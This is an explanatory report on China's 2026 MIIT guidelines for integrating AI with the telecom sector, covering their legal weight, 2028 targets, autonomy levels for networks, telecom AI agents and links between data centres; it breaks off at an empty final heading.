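# China's 2026 guidelines for integrating AI with the telecom sector

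## What the ministry published and where it fits in Chinese policy

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published the *Implementation Opinions on the Innovative Development of "AI + Information and Communications" (2026–2028)* on 10 June 2026. The guidelines aim to use artificial intelligence in running the country's telecom networks, and to expand those networks and the computing power attached to them so that more people and businesses can use AI. They contain 17 tasks in four areas, a few targets for 2028 and some broader goals for 2030.

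MIIT regulates China's telecom sector and steers much of the country's industrial policy, and the guidelines reflect both roles. Some tasks concern how networks should run and how MIIT should supervise them. Others concern phones, home devices and optical chips that MIIT would like Chinese companies to develop. A few state-owned companies, chiefly China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, control the basic telecom networks and are known as the operators. MIIT also expects equipment makers and internet companies to contribute, but few of the network tasks could go ahead without the operators.

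### The document and its legal weight

The guidelines are document no. 121 of 2026 in MIIT's communications series. In a short cover notice dated 3 June, MIIT (工业和信息化部, 2026) addresses them to the industry departments and communications administrations of every province and to "all relevant units", a phrase broad enough to include the operators. The notice's only instruction is to implement the guidelines conscientiously in light of actual conditions. It sets no deadline for a reply and does not ask for local plans.

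Sources date the guidelines differently, mostly because a week passed between signature and publication. Policy trackers tend to use the signing date, 3 June, while Xinhua's *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector* (2026) reported the release on 10 June. China Policy's *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan* gives 12 June, which is wrong.

"Implementation opinions" (实施意见) rank low among Chinese official documents. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations under them. A ministry can make departmental rules, which its minister signs as a formal order and which bind companies and individuals. Opinions, notices and action plans rank below all of these, and higher authorities use them to tell lower offices and an industry what to work on. China's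 Administrative Penalty Law bars these documents from creating fines or other penalties, so an operator that missed one of the 2028 targets would not have broken any law for that reason alone.

Outside observers have classified the guidelines differently. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued implementation opinions* (2026) lists them as a "design requirement", in force since 3 June. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026) lists them as state aid of an unspecified kind, with no implementation date. The first label suggests a technical obligation on manufacturers and the second suggests a subsidy, but the guidelines are a list of tasks, which neither label describes very well. USITO, a trade association for American technology companies in China, describes them better in *MIIT released Implementation Opinions on the Innovative Development*, where it tells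 its members to read the document as a signal of future policy support, pilot projects and standards work.

Although such a document has a low legal rank, it takes effect through the administrative hierarchy, starting with the offices it is addressed to. The communications administrations are MIIT's own offices in the provinces, and they are used to drawing up their own measures. The Shanghai Communications Administration, for example, wrote the *Action Plan for Accelerating the Development of a World-Class Business Environment* (2026), a 15-point programme for the local telecom industry. The industry departments belong to the provincial governments and pass MIIT's plans down to the cities. In one notice, Fujian's industry department (福建省工业和信息化厅, 2026) told city bureaus to add two MIIT action plans on the industrial internet (networks that connect factory equipment and software) to their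 priority tasks for industry, explain them to companies and track progress regularly. The AI and telecom guidelines will probably reach city level in much the same way, though the cover notice leaves each province a good deal of discretion.

MIIT alone signed the 2026 notice. It had issued an earlier set of telecom implementation opinions, *关于进一步深化电信基础设施共建共享 促进“双千兆”网络高质量发展的实施意见*, with 13 other bodies. That document covered the joint building and sharing of telecom infrastructure and had goals for 2025. The other issuers included the housing and transport ministries, whose help telecom builders need, and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which acts for the state as owner of the operators. MIIT can instruct the operators as their regulator, but the commission did not sign the 2026 notice. MIIT mentions "multiple funding channels" in its public explanation but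 gives no sum.

### From a slogan to a sector plan

The plus sign in the title links the guidelines to the "AI Plus" initiative, which Premier Li Qiang announced in the annual government work report in March 2024. The initiative's name recalled the "Internet Plus" campaign of 2015. Both were meant to spread a general-purpose technology through the economy, benefiting other industries as well as the technology industry.

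In August 2025 the State Council turned the slogan into a policy document, the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative*, no. 11 of that year. The document calls for AI to merge widely and deeply with science and technology, industry, consumption and public welfare, among other fields. The national five-year plan for 2026–2030 then called for the initiative's full implementation. MIIT names both documents as the basis for the guidelines in its official explanation. Its Department of Information and Communications Development (2026) published the explanation, *进一步推动人工智能与信息通信深度融合创新发展*, in *China Electronics News* on 16 June.

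A State Council document this broad needs regional and sector plans to supply the details. One regional example is the AI Plus plan that the government of Baotou (包头市人民政府), an industrial city, issued in May 2026. *包头市“人工智能+”行动实施方案（2026—2028年）* (2026) refers to the plan of Baotou's region, Inner Mongolia, and through it to the State Council's opinions. Its main focus is the intelligent transformation of industry. The telecom guidelines, by contrast, are a sector plan. China Policy describes MIIT as converting an umbrella agenda into sector targets, funding channels and technical workstreams. That description fits the workstreams but overstates the rest, since few of the targets have numbers and MIIT gives no amount for the funding.

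The guidelines' tasks on applications cover devices, consumer services, industry and public welfare, which is close to the State Council's own list of priorities. MIIT adds the telecom sector's role in supporting all of these. A hospital or factory that uses a large AI model usually reaches it over a network, and the model runs on computing equipment; in China, telecom operators own a large share of both.

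The last plan in the sequence is the sector's own five-year plan for 2026–2030, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), which became public in September, three months after the guidelines. This ICT five-year plan covers the whole information and communications industry, not only its use of AI, and opens with a table of numerical indicators. For example, the industry's revenue is to rise from 3.8 trillion yuan in 2025 to 4.1 trillion in 2030, and its research spending intensity, as the plan measures it, from 4.7% to 4.8%. The guidelines contain no comparable indicators for 2030.

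### Applying, supporting and merging with AI

MIIT's development department explains the relation between telecoms and AI under three headings: the sector applies AI, supports AI and merges with AI.

Applying AI means using it inside the networks. The operators already do so at every stage, from planning and construction to maintenance and daily operation. The department reports results in predicting faults, saving energy and answering customers. Here the telecom company is the user, and it gets lower costs or better service on a network that would exist anyway.

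Supporting AI means supplying the connections and computing power that AI needs elsewhere in the economy. As a baseline, the department reports that China has 5.009 million 5G base stations, long-distance links running at 400 gigabits per second in live networks, and 1,882 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power". This is a Chinese statistical category, which a Georgetown University translation of MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* explains as computing optimised for AI applications.

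One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) calculations per second, so the national figure is roughly 1.9 × 10^21. That figure is for calculations at 16-bit precision (FP16). The precision matters because a 64-bit calculation is far more work for a chip than a 16-bit one. For example, an earlier plan for the city of Shenzhen, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, set 2025 targets of 14 EFLOPS of general computing at 32-bit precision, 25 of intelligent computing at 16-bit and 2 of supercomputing at 64-bit, which should not be added together.

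Merging with AI is the vaguest of the three. 5G and optical fibre already connect customers' equipment, so an operator can add AI to the connection and sell the two as one service, using data that would otherwise only pass through. The department's examples are machine-vision inspection, in which cameras and software look for defects on a production line, and the precise control of equipment. It concedes that key technologies, the path to integration and the business models all still present problems. The business models may prove the hardest to solve, since a factory can buy its connection from an operator and its AI from someone else.

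These headings correspond to the first three areas of the guidelines, and the fourth covers supervision and standards. The match is inexact in places. For example, MIIT lists cloud services for AI under the upgrading of the telecom industry itself, although the customers for these services are mostly outside the industry.

### Targets for 2028 and goals for 2030

The targets refer to AI agents and latency. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal using tools, such as other software. Latency is the time data takes to travel between two points, measured either one way or as a round trip.

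| | By 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall state | AI and telecoms begin to reinforce each other | A stage of technological leadership, thriving industry, security and AI for all |
| Networks and technology | High-level network autonomy at an initial stage; intelligent operations and services at an internationally advanced level | Significant breakthroughs in the core technologies for integrating AI with networks |
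| Uses | More than 30 high-value uses; a number of typical applications and specialised agents | A complete system for joint innovation and a complete industrial ecosystem |
| Computing | At least 75% coverage of one-millisecond access to computing power in metropolitan areas | Much stronger services that combine sensing, communications, computing and intelligence |

Only two entries in the 2028 column contain a number. Progress towards the target of 30 high-value uses is easy to count once someone decides which uses are of high value. MIIT will presumably decide this itself, so it is unlikely to miss the target.

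The 75% target looks firmer, but it is a coverage rate, and the sentence that sets it does not specify what the 75% is a share of. It could be land area, population, business premises or something else. China Policy translates it as 75 percent of urban areas, but the Chinese wording does not mention urban areas. Cities have worked with similar latency figures before. A draft plan for Guangzhou, *广州市推进算力基础设施高质量发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, aims for no more than 1 millisecond between AI computing centres inside the city and no more than 3 milliseconds to the regional computing hub at Shaoguan.

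Network autonomy is the degree to which a network monitors, decides and acts without people, on a scale from L0 (manual) to L5 (fully autonomous). MIIT's target is to "initially" achieve "high-level" autonomy, but the target sentence doesn't specify a level on this scale or the share of the network that has to reach it. MIIT could therefore declare the target met while some networks were still well behind others.

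The 2030 column has no numbers, as Lexis China's fuller English summary, *MIIT to Boost AI Integration with Information and Communications Sector* (2026), also shows. One reason to give the 2030 goals less weight is that the plan period ends in 2028. They describe where MIIT hopes the sector will be two years later, and another document would have to provide the tasks for those two years. Numerical targets for 2030, including those for computing power, are in the ICT five-year plan.

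### The 17 tasks and the three special actions

The tasks themselves are more specific than the goals. The table follows the order in which MIIT's development department lists them.

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Intelligent upgrading of the telecom industry (six) | 1. AI in 5G-Advanced, 6G, optical and other network technologies<br>2. AI models and agents for networks<br>3. Computing power and AI inside network equipment<br>4. AI in all stages of building and running networks<br>5. Running AI models at the network's edge, close to users<br>6. Better cloud services for AI |
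| Foundations for AI (three) | 7. Faster long-distance and city networks<br>8. Computing sites at hub, regional and edge level<br>9. Joint supply of computing and network services |
| Integrated applications (four) | 10. New AI devices<br>11. Consumer services<br>12. Services for industry, including small firms<br>13. Health, education and care |
| Governance of the industry (four) | 14. AI tools for MIIT's own supervision<br>15. Security, including the fight against telecom fraud<br>16. Technical standards<br>17. Public services such as trials and grading systems |

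The Chinese text uses verbs of varying strength for its 17 tasks, which gives some idea of how confident MIIT is in each. MIIT wants to "accelerate construction" of long-distance networks running at 400 and 800 gigabits per second, a phrase used for technology that already works. City networks of 400 gigabits and above are to be introduced "in an orderly way". MIIT wants only to "explore" computing power inside network equipment and AI models at the edge, with the edge models guided by the needs of particular uses, so less can be expected from these tasks than from those with firmer wording.

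MIIT's text also includes three special actions, set in boxes, which 新华网's *3年内城域算力1毫秒时延圈覆盖率有望不低于75%* (2026) lists by name. The first aims to improve network autonomy, which is also the subject of the 2028 target.

The second concerns the technology and industry behind networks for AI computing. According to China Policy, it covers research and testing of high-speed optical and switching chips, switches that keep a signal as light, and co-packaged optics, in which the optical parts sit in the same package as the chip. It also covers optical links for "supernodes", groups of AI processors with connections fast enough for them to work as one large machine. This is familiar industrial policy, and much of it concerns equipment inside data centres, which most people would not call telecoms.

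The third action covers AI computing as a service. MIIT wants platforms that offer computing power, data, models and applications together, and environments where a company can train a model, test it in a realistic setting and put it on the market. The stated purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI in China's key industries.

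## Using AI to run telecom networks

By September 2026 China had more than 5.15 million 5G base stations, according to 新华网. Operators have to monitor all of them day and night, along with the fibre and routers behind them. The first area of the guidelines and the first special action both aim to pass more of this work to software.

Operators were automating their networks well before the current generation of AI. *AI in Network 智能自治网络案例报告* (2019), a collection of cases from the mobile operators' association GSMA, already included planning robots, traffic forecasts and the automatic deployment of new sites. Tools like these each did one job. A language model can read an alarm log, look up the manual and draft repair commands, which now makes it more realistic to automate a whole chain of work.

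### The control loop and the six levels

An autonomous network runs a control loop with four steps:

1. **Sense.** Equipment reports its alarms, traffic, temperature and signal quality.
2. **Analyse.** Software works out what the reports mean, for example that a single fault explains 300 alarms.
3. **Decide.** It chooses a response.
4. **Act.** It sends commands to the equipment, then returns to the first step to see whether they worked.

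AI that runs a telecom network works much like a thermostat, which uses one measurement to control one switch. But a network has millions of measurements, and a command that helps one group of customers can harm another.

Someone also has to set the loop's goal, which engineers call the "intent". An example is "keep video calls smooth in the stadium tonight". The software turns the intent into settings for particular base stations, but at the lower levels of autonomy people do this themselves.

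TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers, defines the most widely used scale for network automation. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, has a very similar one. Both resemble the levels for self-driving cars, and both depend on which parts of the work people do and which the system does.

| Level | Acting | Sensing | Analysing | Deciding | Handling intent |
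|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| L1, assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Both | People | People | People |
| L3, conditional autonomy | Software | Software | Both | Both | People |
| L4, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Both |
| L5, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

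Levels L1 to L4 apply only to selected situations, and only L5 requires software to manage the network in every situation. A network can therefore be at L4 for saving energy at night and at L2 for repairing cables, so saying an operator "has reached L4" means little unless the operator lists the jobs it covers.

### How evaluators score a level

Evaluators usually pick a job, break it into tasks, judge the level of each task and take a weighted average of those levels. This is why operators' ratings can have a decimal point.

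The choice of weights can change an operator's level even when its network stays the same. For example, an operator that scores 4, 4, 3, 4 and 2 on the five tasks involved in handling a fault gets 3.4 with equal weights, which rounds to L3. If the first two tasks count for 30% each, the next two for 15% each and the last for 10%, it scores 3.65 and can round up to L4.

*算网大脑智能化水平分级方法研究*, a Chinese journal article, applies similar reasoning to the software that allocates computing and network resources together. It proposes choosing what to evaluate, breaking down the process and then accounting for limiting indicators. The last step is sensible if it stops a system from earning a high level merely because people no longer take part. For example, a network that handles every fault without staff but gets a third of them wrong shouldn't count as advanced.

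MIIT may yet produce its own scale. Its development department lists research into a grading system for network intelligence among the tasks on public services, so the ministry could decide how to measure its 2028 target some time after setting it.

### One cut fibre at L2, L3 and L4

China published its first industry standards for autonomous networks in 2026. 中华网's *中国移动牵头推动我国首批自智网络行业标准正式发布* (2026), a publicity article about China Mobile's part in drafting them, describes four. The standard on overall architecture took effect on 1 June, and those on intent, knowledge and abnormal events followed on 1 September. The architecture has four layers of management, from pieces of equipment up to the operator's business, and separate control loops for resources, services and business.

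The standard on abnormal events shows most clearly what the levels mean in practice. It sorts events into risks, degradations and interruptions, and divides the response into five steps: identifying the event, locating it, planning what to do, carrying out the plan and reporting back.

When an excavator cuts a fibre cable between two cities, alarms arrive from the transmission equipment at both ends, from routers that used the link and from base stations further away. Most of these alarms are only symptoms of the cut. The table applies the general definitions of the levels to this case.

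| Step | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Software collects and filters the alarms; an engineer recognises a cable fault | Software groups the alarms and suggests a cable fault | Software identifies the cable fault and the affected customers |
| Locate | An engineer orders a test and reads the result | Software runs the test; an engineer checks doubtful results | Software combines the test with cable maps and gives a location |
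| Plan | An engineer chooses another route for the traffic | Software proposes routes and an engineer approves one | Software compares routes, checks their capacity and chooses |
| Carry out | Software runs a script that the engineer has selected | Software changes the route after approval | Software changes the route and sends a repair crew |
| Report back | An engineer confirms that service has returned | Software tests the service; an engineer closes the case | Software tests the service, and reverses the change if it made things worse |

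Much of this is possible without a language model. An instrument can locate the break by sending a pulse of light down the fibre and timing the reflection. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass, so a reflection that returns after 0.4 milliseconds has travelled 80 kilometres, and the break is 40 kilometres away. Many optical networks also keep a spare path ready and switch to it within about 50 milliseconds. AI is more useful when the spare path has failed too, or when the only alternative is nearly full and someone has to decide whose traffic gets priority.

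Even at L4, people still set priorities (such as putting hospitals before video streaming), handle cases outside the software's permitted range, and drive out to splice broken fiber. Autonomy can greatly shorten the time it takes to restore service, but it does much less to shorten the time it takes to repair the cable. An operator that advertises faster "repairs" should specify which of the two it measured.

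Letting software act faster than people can check can also be dangerous. In July 2022 a configuration error during an upgrade left more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian operator, without service for about a day. People made that error, but an agent with permission to change a network's core could make the same one. *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, the ICT five-year plan, includes a national capability for testing extreme network accidents and a system for assessing the safety of AI in network maintenance, so MIIT evidently takes the risk seriously. The guidelines also call for risk testing of network agents.

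### Whether "high-level" autonomy means L4

The 2028 target doesn't name a level. It uses the phrase 高等级自智, literally "high-grade self-intelligence", which Xinhua renders as "high-level autonomous intelligence".

L4 is still the most likely meaning. TM Forum calls L4 "high" autonomy, and Chinese companies use an adjective with nearly the same meaning, 高阶, for that level. China Mobile uses it in its publicity, and the equipment maker ZTE (中兴通讯) uses it in the title of its 2026 white paper, *共筑生态，智联未来 L4高阶自智网络的思考与实践*. L3 would also be an odd target for 2028, since China Mobile set a goal in 2021 of reaching L4 by 2025.

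In February 2026, four months before the guidelines, MIIT's Shanghai office published an action plan to reach L4 by the end of 2028, the same deadline as in the guidelines. The plan uses L4 "as defined by international standard organizations", in the English wording of GMT8 Press' *Shanghai* (2026). An MIIT office had therefore already set a numbered target, though only for one rich and densely built city.

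Shanghai also aims for a 60% "intelligent penetration rate" in wireless networks and 35,000 base stations that combine three radio carriers using 5G-Advanced, an upgrade to 5G. For wired networks, the target is 40% each for routers, home broadband gateways, optical transport sites, AI agents on the IP network, and new or renovated sites where fibre broadband lines meet the operator's network.

These percentages are easier to check than a level of autonomy, but Shanghai could hit all its equipment targets without reaching L4. An operator could install AI-capable routers in 40% of its sites and still have engineers approve every change, which would leave it at L3. An operator could also reach a high level of autonomy without AI-capable routers, since central software can control fairly ordinary ones.

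The word "initially" in the national target probably matters more than the exact level, since reaching L4 for a few common jobs in the better-equipped provinces might meet the target. A later plan for a new generation of communications networks, *新一代通信网建设实施方案* (2026), sets goals for 2030. MIIT, the internet regulator and the state planning commission issued it in November 2026 to provincial governments, ministries and central state-owned companies with the State Council's approval, so it carries more weight than the guidelines. MIIT's official commentary, *《新一代通信网建设实施方案》解读* (2026), lists high-level autonomous networks among the plan's tasks, to be built "gradually". MIIT evidently expects the work to continue well after 2028.

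### Telecom models and network agents

The guidelines support large AI models for telecom networks and agents based on those models. The training data for general models includes a good deal about telecoms from public standards and textbooks. It includes much less of the information a network engineer relies on, such as the operator's cable records, its past faults and the quirks of equipment from several manufacturers. Operators hold this information and can use it to train a model further or let a model look it up.

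The Chinese standard on knowledge management distinguishes knowledge of facts, principles, skills and people. Knowledge of people matters in network operations because how long a fault lasts often depends on knowing who can unlock a particular equipment room.

MIIT also wants large and small models to work together, mainly because tasks in a network run at very different speeds. A 5G base station commonly decides every half millisecond which phones may send and receive. A large language model takes seconds to write an answer, which is thousands of times too slow. A small model can forecast traffic or classify signals close to the equipment, while the large model interprets an engineer's request, chooses which small models to use and explains the result. The large model can misread a request without disrupting the radio network, as long as the small models and the equipment stay within fixed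 limits.

Several agents can then divide the work. ZTE's white paper includes cases on agents that monitor faults, change the configuration of a transport network and handle complaints about home broadband. If a customer reports a slow connection, the complaints agent could query the monitoring agent to check whether a known fault explains it. If the cause is a wrong setting, the configuration agent could prepare a correction. Today, departments often pass such a case to one another as a work order. A section of ZTE's paper covers maintenance without work orders.

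Agents with different goals are harder to coordinate. At night, an energy-saving agent may switch off a radio carrier that a service-quality agent would keep on, even though both are working correctly. The operator has to rank the goals beforehand or let a third system decide, and it needs a record of what each agent did in case customers lose service. Agents from different suppliers also need a common protocol, which the guidelines treat as a technology for China to develop itself.

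MIIT applies all this to six stages of an operator's work, which Chinese engineers compress into the six characters 规建维优营服:

- In planning, a model can estimate where traffic will outgrow the network.
- In construction, it can compare photographs of a finished site with the design.
- In maintenance, it can look for equipment that is likely to fail.
- In optimisation, it can adjust antennas and radio settings as demand moves.
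- In business operations, it can match services to customers.
- In customer service, it can diagnose a problem during the call.

The development department describes the aim as moving from intelligence at single points to cooperation across domains. Domains are the separately managed parts of a network, such as radio, transport and core, and automation tends to stop at the boundaries between them. A radio team's software may detect poor service at 50 base stations but have no access to the transport system, which would show that they share a cut cable. Joining the systems up requires common data formats and some agreement between departments about who may change what, which is slow organisational work that a better model won't do for the operator.

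Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, pointed to a similar problem when the guidelines came out. In an interview for 每日经济新闻's *信息通信业迎利好！* (2026), Pan said that combining networks and AI in working systems was difficult, and cited fragmented standards and a shortage of people trained in both fields. The ICT five-year plan addresses part of this with datasets, large models and agents for keeping networks running safely. It describes a future maintenance workforce of "natural persons, digital humans and intelligent robots".

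### AI inside equipment and the radio link

Most of the tools above run on central servers and send instructions to the network. The guidelines also propose to "explore" putting AI computing power inside network equipment, which would help the equipment recognise types of traffic, schedule and optimise that traffic, and defend against attacks. For instance, a router might use the size and timing of packets to tell a video call from a file backup, even when both are encrypted, and send the call first. Running AI for customers on the same equipment, called edge inference, is a separate task.

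The ICT five-year plan lists routers, switches and security devices with AI capabilities as products for this purpose. In the passage that 钛媒体's *三部门* (2026) quotes, the November network plan calls for a faster upgrade of network equipment, but uses only the word "explore" for computing power and algorithms in edge devices. So half a year after the guidelines, MIIT had still not committed itself on edge computing power and algorithms.

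Electricity use is one reason for caution. If an AI processor added 100 watts to each of 5.15 million base stations, the added demand would be 515 megawatts, or about 4.5 terawatt-hours over a year of continuous use. The 100-watt figure is an assumption, and operators would not equip every station. But a processor has to save more energy than it uses, or improve the service enough to pay for itself.

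Using AI in the radio link, or "air interface", is a more fundamental change because it alters how a phone and a base station communicate. 中国网's *中国发布丨工信部* (2026) lists an intelligent air interface among the core technologies that the guidelines call on Chinese researchers to develop. International work on it has concentrated on three uses.

One use of AI is in channel feedback. To aim its signal well, a base station needs to know how buildings and movement distort the signal on its way to each phone. The phone measures this distortion and sends back a report. With 32 antenna ports and 13 frequency bands, a full report would contain 416 complex numbers, and the phone would have to send a new one as the user moved, so current systems send a simplified description. With AI, a neural network in the phone compresses the measurements and another in the base station reconstructs them. The two networks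 must be compatible, but different companies make the phone and the base station, and neither wants to share its model.

Another use is choosing a beam. At high frequencies, a base station sends narrow beams and has to find the best one for each phone. It could measure 16 of 64 beams, for example, and use a model to predict which of the 64 is strongest. The third use is positioning. A model can learn how signals reflect inside a building and estimate a phone's location even when walls block the direct signal.

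3GPP studied all three for Release 18 of its standards, the first release of 5G-Advanced, and wrote specifications for beam prediction and positioning in Release 19. MIIT's aim is therefore realistic for 5G-Advanced, at least as far as the standards are concerned. Phones and base stations still have to support the new functions, and a model trained in one city may do worse in another with different streets and buildings.

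The guidelines also mention "native" network intelligence, which means designing AI into the network architecture from the start. A modest precedent is the 5G core-network function that collects data and supplies analyses to other functions. A 6G network could go further and treat collecting data, training models and distributing them as ordinary network services, like setting up a call. The ICT five-year plan lists native AI among the key technologies for 6G research. Under the plan, commercial 6G is expected "at an appropriate time" before the end of 2030, so work on native AI during the guidelines' period will mostly consist of research, trials and debates over standards.

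### Evidence from operators and outside tests

The evidence for all this is uneven. The development department attaches no figures to the results it credits the operators with.

Operators' ratings of their own autonomy are not much more informative. China Mobile's target date for L4 passed at the end of 2025. In August 2026, its publicity on the new standards said the industry was still "actively promoting" the large-scale deployment of L4 capabilities, which suggests that L4 was working in some places but was not yet the norm. TM Forum's *China Telecom Best Practices for Level 4 Autonomous Cloud* describes how another operator runs and maintains its network. Best practices show what an operator can do where it has tried hardest, but the 2028 target is for networks in general.

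Energy should be the easiest benefit to measure, since base stations have electricity meters. The usual way to save it is to forecast when demand will be low and put parts of the radio to sleep. In a London trial that Vodafone and Ericsson reported in 2024, AI-controlled sleep and related features cut the daily power use of 5G radio units by up to 33%. That was the best result, and a radio unit is only one part of a site. Operators also put radios to sleep on fixed timetables long before they used AI, so a fair test would compare AI with a good timetable, at similar sites and with the same quality of service. Few published savings figures come from such a comparison.

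None of the 13 main indicators in the ICT five-year plan measures autonomy, but the plan does have an energy-related indicator, which requires carbon dioxide emissions per unit of telecom business to fall by 17% over five years. The plan also projects that the volume of business will grow by 7% a year, or about 40% in total. Together these figures imply that total emissions will be roughly 16% higher in 2030 than in 2025 (1.40 × 0.83 = 1.16). The sector's emissions could therefore keep rising even if energy-saving AI works as intended.

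Some tests of language models were not designed by the operators, and the clearest results are in customer service. *τ²-Bench*, which the software company Sierra published in June 2025, includes a telecom section in which a model helps a simulated customer whose phone doesn't work properly. The model can change the account, but only the customer can change the phone's settings, so the model has to give instructions and respond to what the customer reports. The score depends on whether the phone works at the end. No model scored above 49% when the test came out, but two months later OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96.7%. This shows that models have the basic ability to guide a customer through fixing a phone problem, though real customers are less patient and describe their problems less clearly than simulated ones.

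Sana and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, built a set of simulated 5G measurement records to test how well language models diagnose network faults (*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, 2025). In each record, the data speed drops along a stretch of road, and the model has to pick the cause from eight possibilities, such as an antenna with the wrong tilt. The open models they tried were right in about a third of cases or fewer. After training on worked examples and then by trial and error, a fairly small model was right more than nine times out of ten.

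This is decent support for MIIT's emphasis on telecom-specific models, but Huawei sells network equipment and made both the training data and the test. Eight known causes are also far fewer than a real network can produce, and general models have improved a lot since 2025, so the advantage of special training may have shrunk. Neither test covers letting the software change a live network without approval, which is the step that separates L3 from L4.

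The guidelines call for intelligent operations to reach an "internationally advanced level" by 2028. In Chinese technical evaluations, "internationally advanced" (国际先进) conventionally ranks below "internationally leading" (国际领先), so the target is to be in the top group, not necessarily ahead of it. Foreign operators are working on the same things. *通信障害をAIが自動復旧する、ドコモやauが進める運用の裏側* (藤岡, 2026) describes how the Japanese operators Docomo and au use AI to restore service automatically after faults. In March 2025, Deutsche Telekom announced an agent, built with Google Cloud, that monitors its radio network for problems and can correct some of them.

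Chinese operators probably belong in this group already. According to China Mobile's publicity, the Chinese work has contributed to documents of TM Forum, 3GPP and the European standards body ETSI. Nokia helped to draft the Chinese standard on knowledge management. However, influence over standards does not show that a network is well run, and two operators' ratings are comparable only if both scored the same jobs with the same weights. Customers would learn more from how many hours of service they lose each year and how long it takes to restore service, but the 2028 target mentions neither.

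## Long-distance links between data centres

Most of China's demand for computing comes from the east, but land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In February 2022, MIIT and three other government bodies launched East Data, West Computing, a national programme that places data centres in the west to serve customers in the east. The second area of the guidelines begins with the long-distance links this arrangement needs.

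Four of the programme's eight hubs are close to large populations: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and power are plentiful relative to local demand. By 2024 the programme had attracted 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment, according to Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025).

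Estimates of the saving on electricity vary widely. 中华网's *东数西算八大枢纽节点对比* (2026) gives industrial prices of 0.2 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and 0.6 to 1.0 in the east, but also puts eastern prices only 30 to 40% higher. Even a gap of 0.1 yuan would save a 100-megawatt data centre about 88 million yuan a year at full load.

Using data centres in the west means sending data over long distances. State broadcaster CCTV (2026), in *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长*, sums up the division of labour as urgent jobs in the east and slow jobs in the west. How much work counts as "slow" depends partly on the network, and a western data centre may stand idle if customers can't reach it cheaply.

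### What MIIT wants operators to build

The guidelines call for backbone links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second (Gbps). These speeds are per wavelength of light, and one fibre carries dozens of wavelengths at once. Huawei's sales brochure *全系列400G/800G解决方案* describes a national backbone, evidently China Mobile's, with 80 wavelengths per fibre line. Moving from 100 to 400 Gbps per wavelength raised each line's capacity from 8 to 32 terabits per second (Tbps). The backbone's links total more than 190,000 km.

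Going from 400 to 800 Gbps won't necessarily double capacity again. If the equipment sends twice as many light signals per second, each wavelength takes up about twice as much of the fibre's spectrum, so only about half as many fit. If it packs more bits into each signal instead, the fibre's total capacity rises, but noise makes the signals unreadable after a shorter distance. Operators may therefore keep 400 Gbps on their longest routes for some time.

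MIIT also wants better routes between the hubs in eastern, central and western China. *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, the ICT five-year plan, specifically calls for direct fibre links. Many older cables follow national highways and pass through provincial capitals. Every 200 km of detour adds a millisecond in each direction. Operators now lay more of their trunk cable beside high-speed railways, which tend to be straighter.

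Internet exchange points address another kind of detour. If a customer and a data centre use different operators, traffic between them has to cross from one network to the other. When the nearest crossing point is 500 km in the wrong direction, the data travels up to 1,000 km further. The guidelines call for a better layout of both the direct connection points between the operators' backbones and the newer exchange centres that internet and cloud companies can also join.

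The last of these measures is to remove layers between the core of the network and its edge. Data from a factory may pass through district, city and provincial routers before it reaches the backbone. A lightly loaded router adds only microseconds, but a congested one can hold data for several milliseconds and may discard some of it. With fewer layers, data passes through fewer routers where it could be delayed or lost.

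Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) lists all these measures in English. The only figures in them are the line speeds.

### Speed and delay on a 1,500 km route

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre. A link between an eastern city and a western hub is roughly 1,500 km long, so light takes 7.5 milliseconds to cross it and 15 milliseconds to make the round trip. The table shows what changes with a faster link. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The last column gives the amount of data a sender can transmit before the first confirmation of receipt comes back.

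| Link speed | Round-trip delay | Time to move one petabyte | Data in flight during one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | 15 ms | 22.2 hours | 188 MB |
| 400 Gbps | 15 ms | 5.6 hours | 750 MB |
| 800 Gbps | 15 ms | 2.8 hours | 1,500 MB |

The calculation assumes that the link runs at full capacity throughout and ignores equipment delays. A faster link shortens the transfer time proportionally but does not change the propagation delay. A short chatbot question, perhaps a kilobyte, takes 20 billionths of a second to transmit at 400 Gbps, so almost all the network delay comes from distance.

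According to China Policy, MIIT is using faster long-distance links to reduce latency in East Data, West Computing. Faster links can reduce the latency caused by congestion, since spare capacity shortens queues. But only a shorter route or a different kind of fibre can reduce the rest. The ICT five-year plan supports research on one alternative, hollow-core fibre. Light travels about 50% faster through air than through glass, so a hollow-core cable could cut the round trip in the example from 15 to about 10 milliseconds. Hollow-core fibre is expensive, and operators have little experience of running it over such distances.

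According to 中华网, China had more than 70 computing corridors by March 2026 and had largely achieved a "20-millisecond zone" between the eight hubs, with 12.4 milliseconds on the fastest link. The article doesn't trace these figures to an official document, and they are hard to interpret because it doesn't say whether the delays are one-way or round-trip. For example, Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, is about 1,800 km in a straight line from Shaoguan in Guangdong. Over a realistic 2,500 km cable between them, a signal would take 12.5 milliseconds one way, which is within the 20-millisecond limit, but 25 milliseconds for the round trip, which exceeds it.

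### Why lost data costs more over distance

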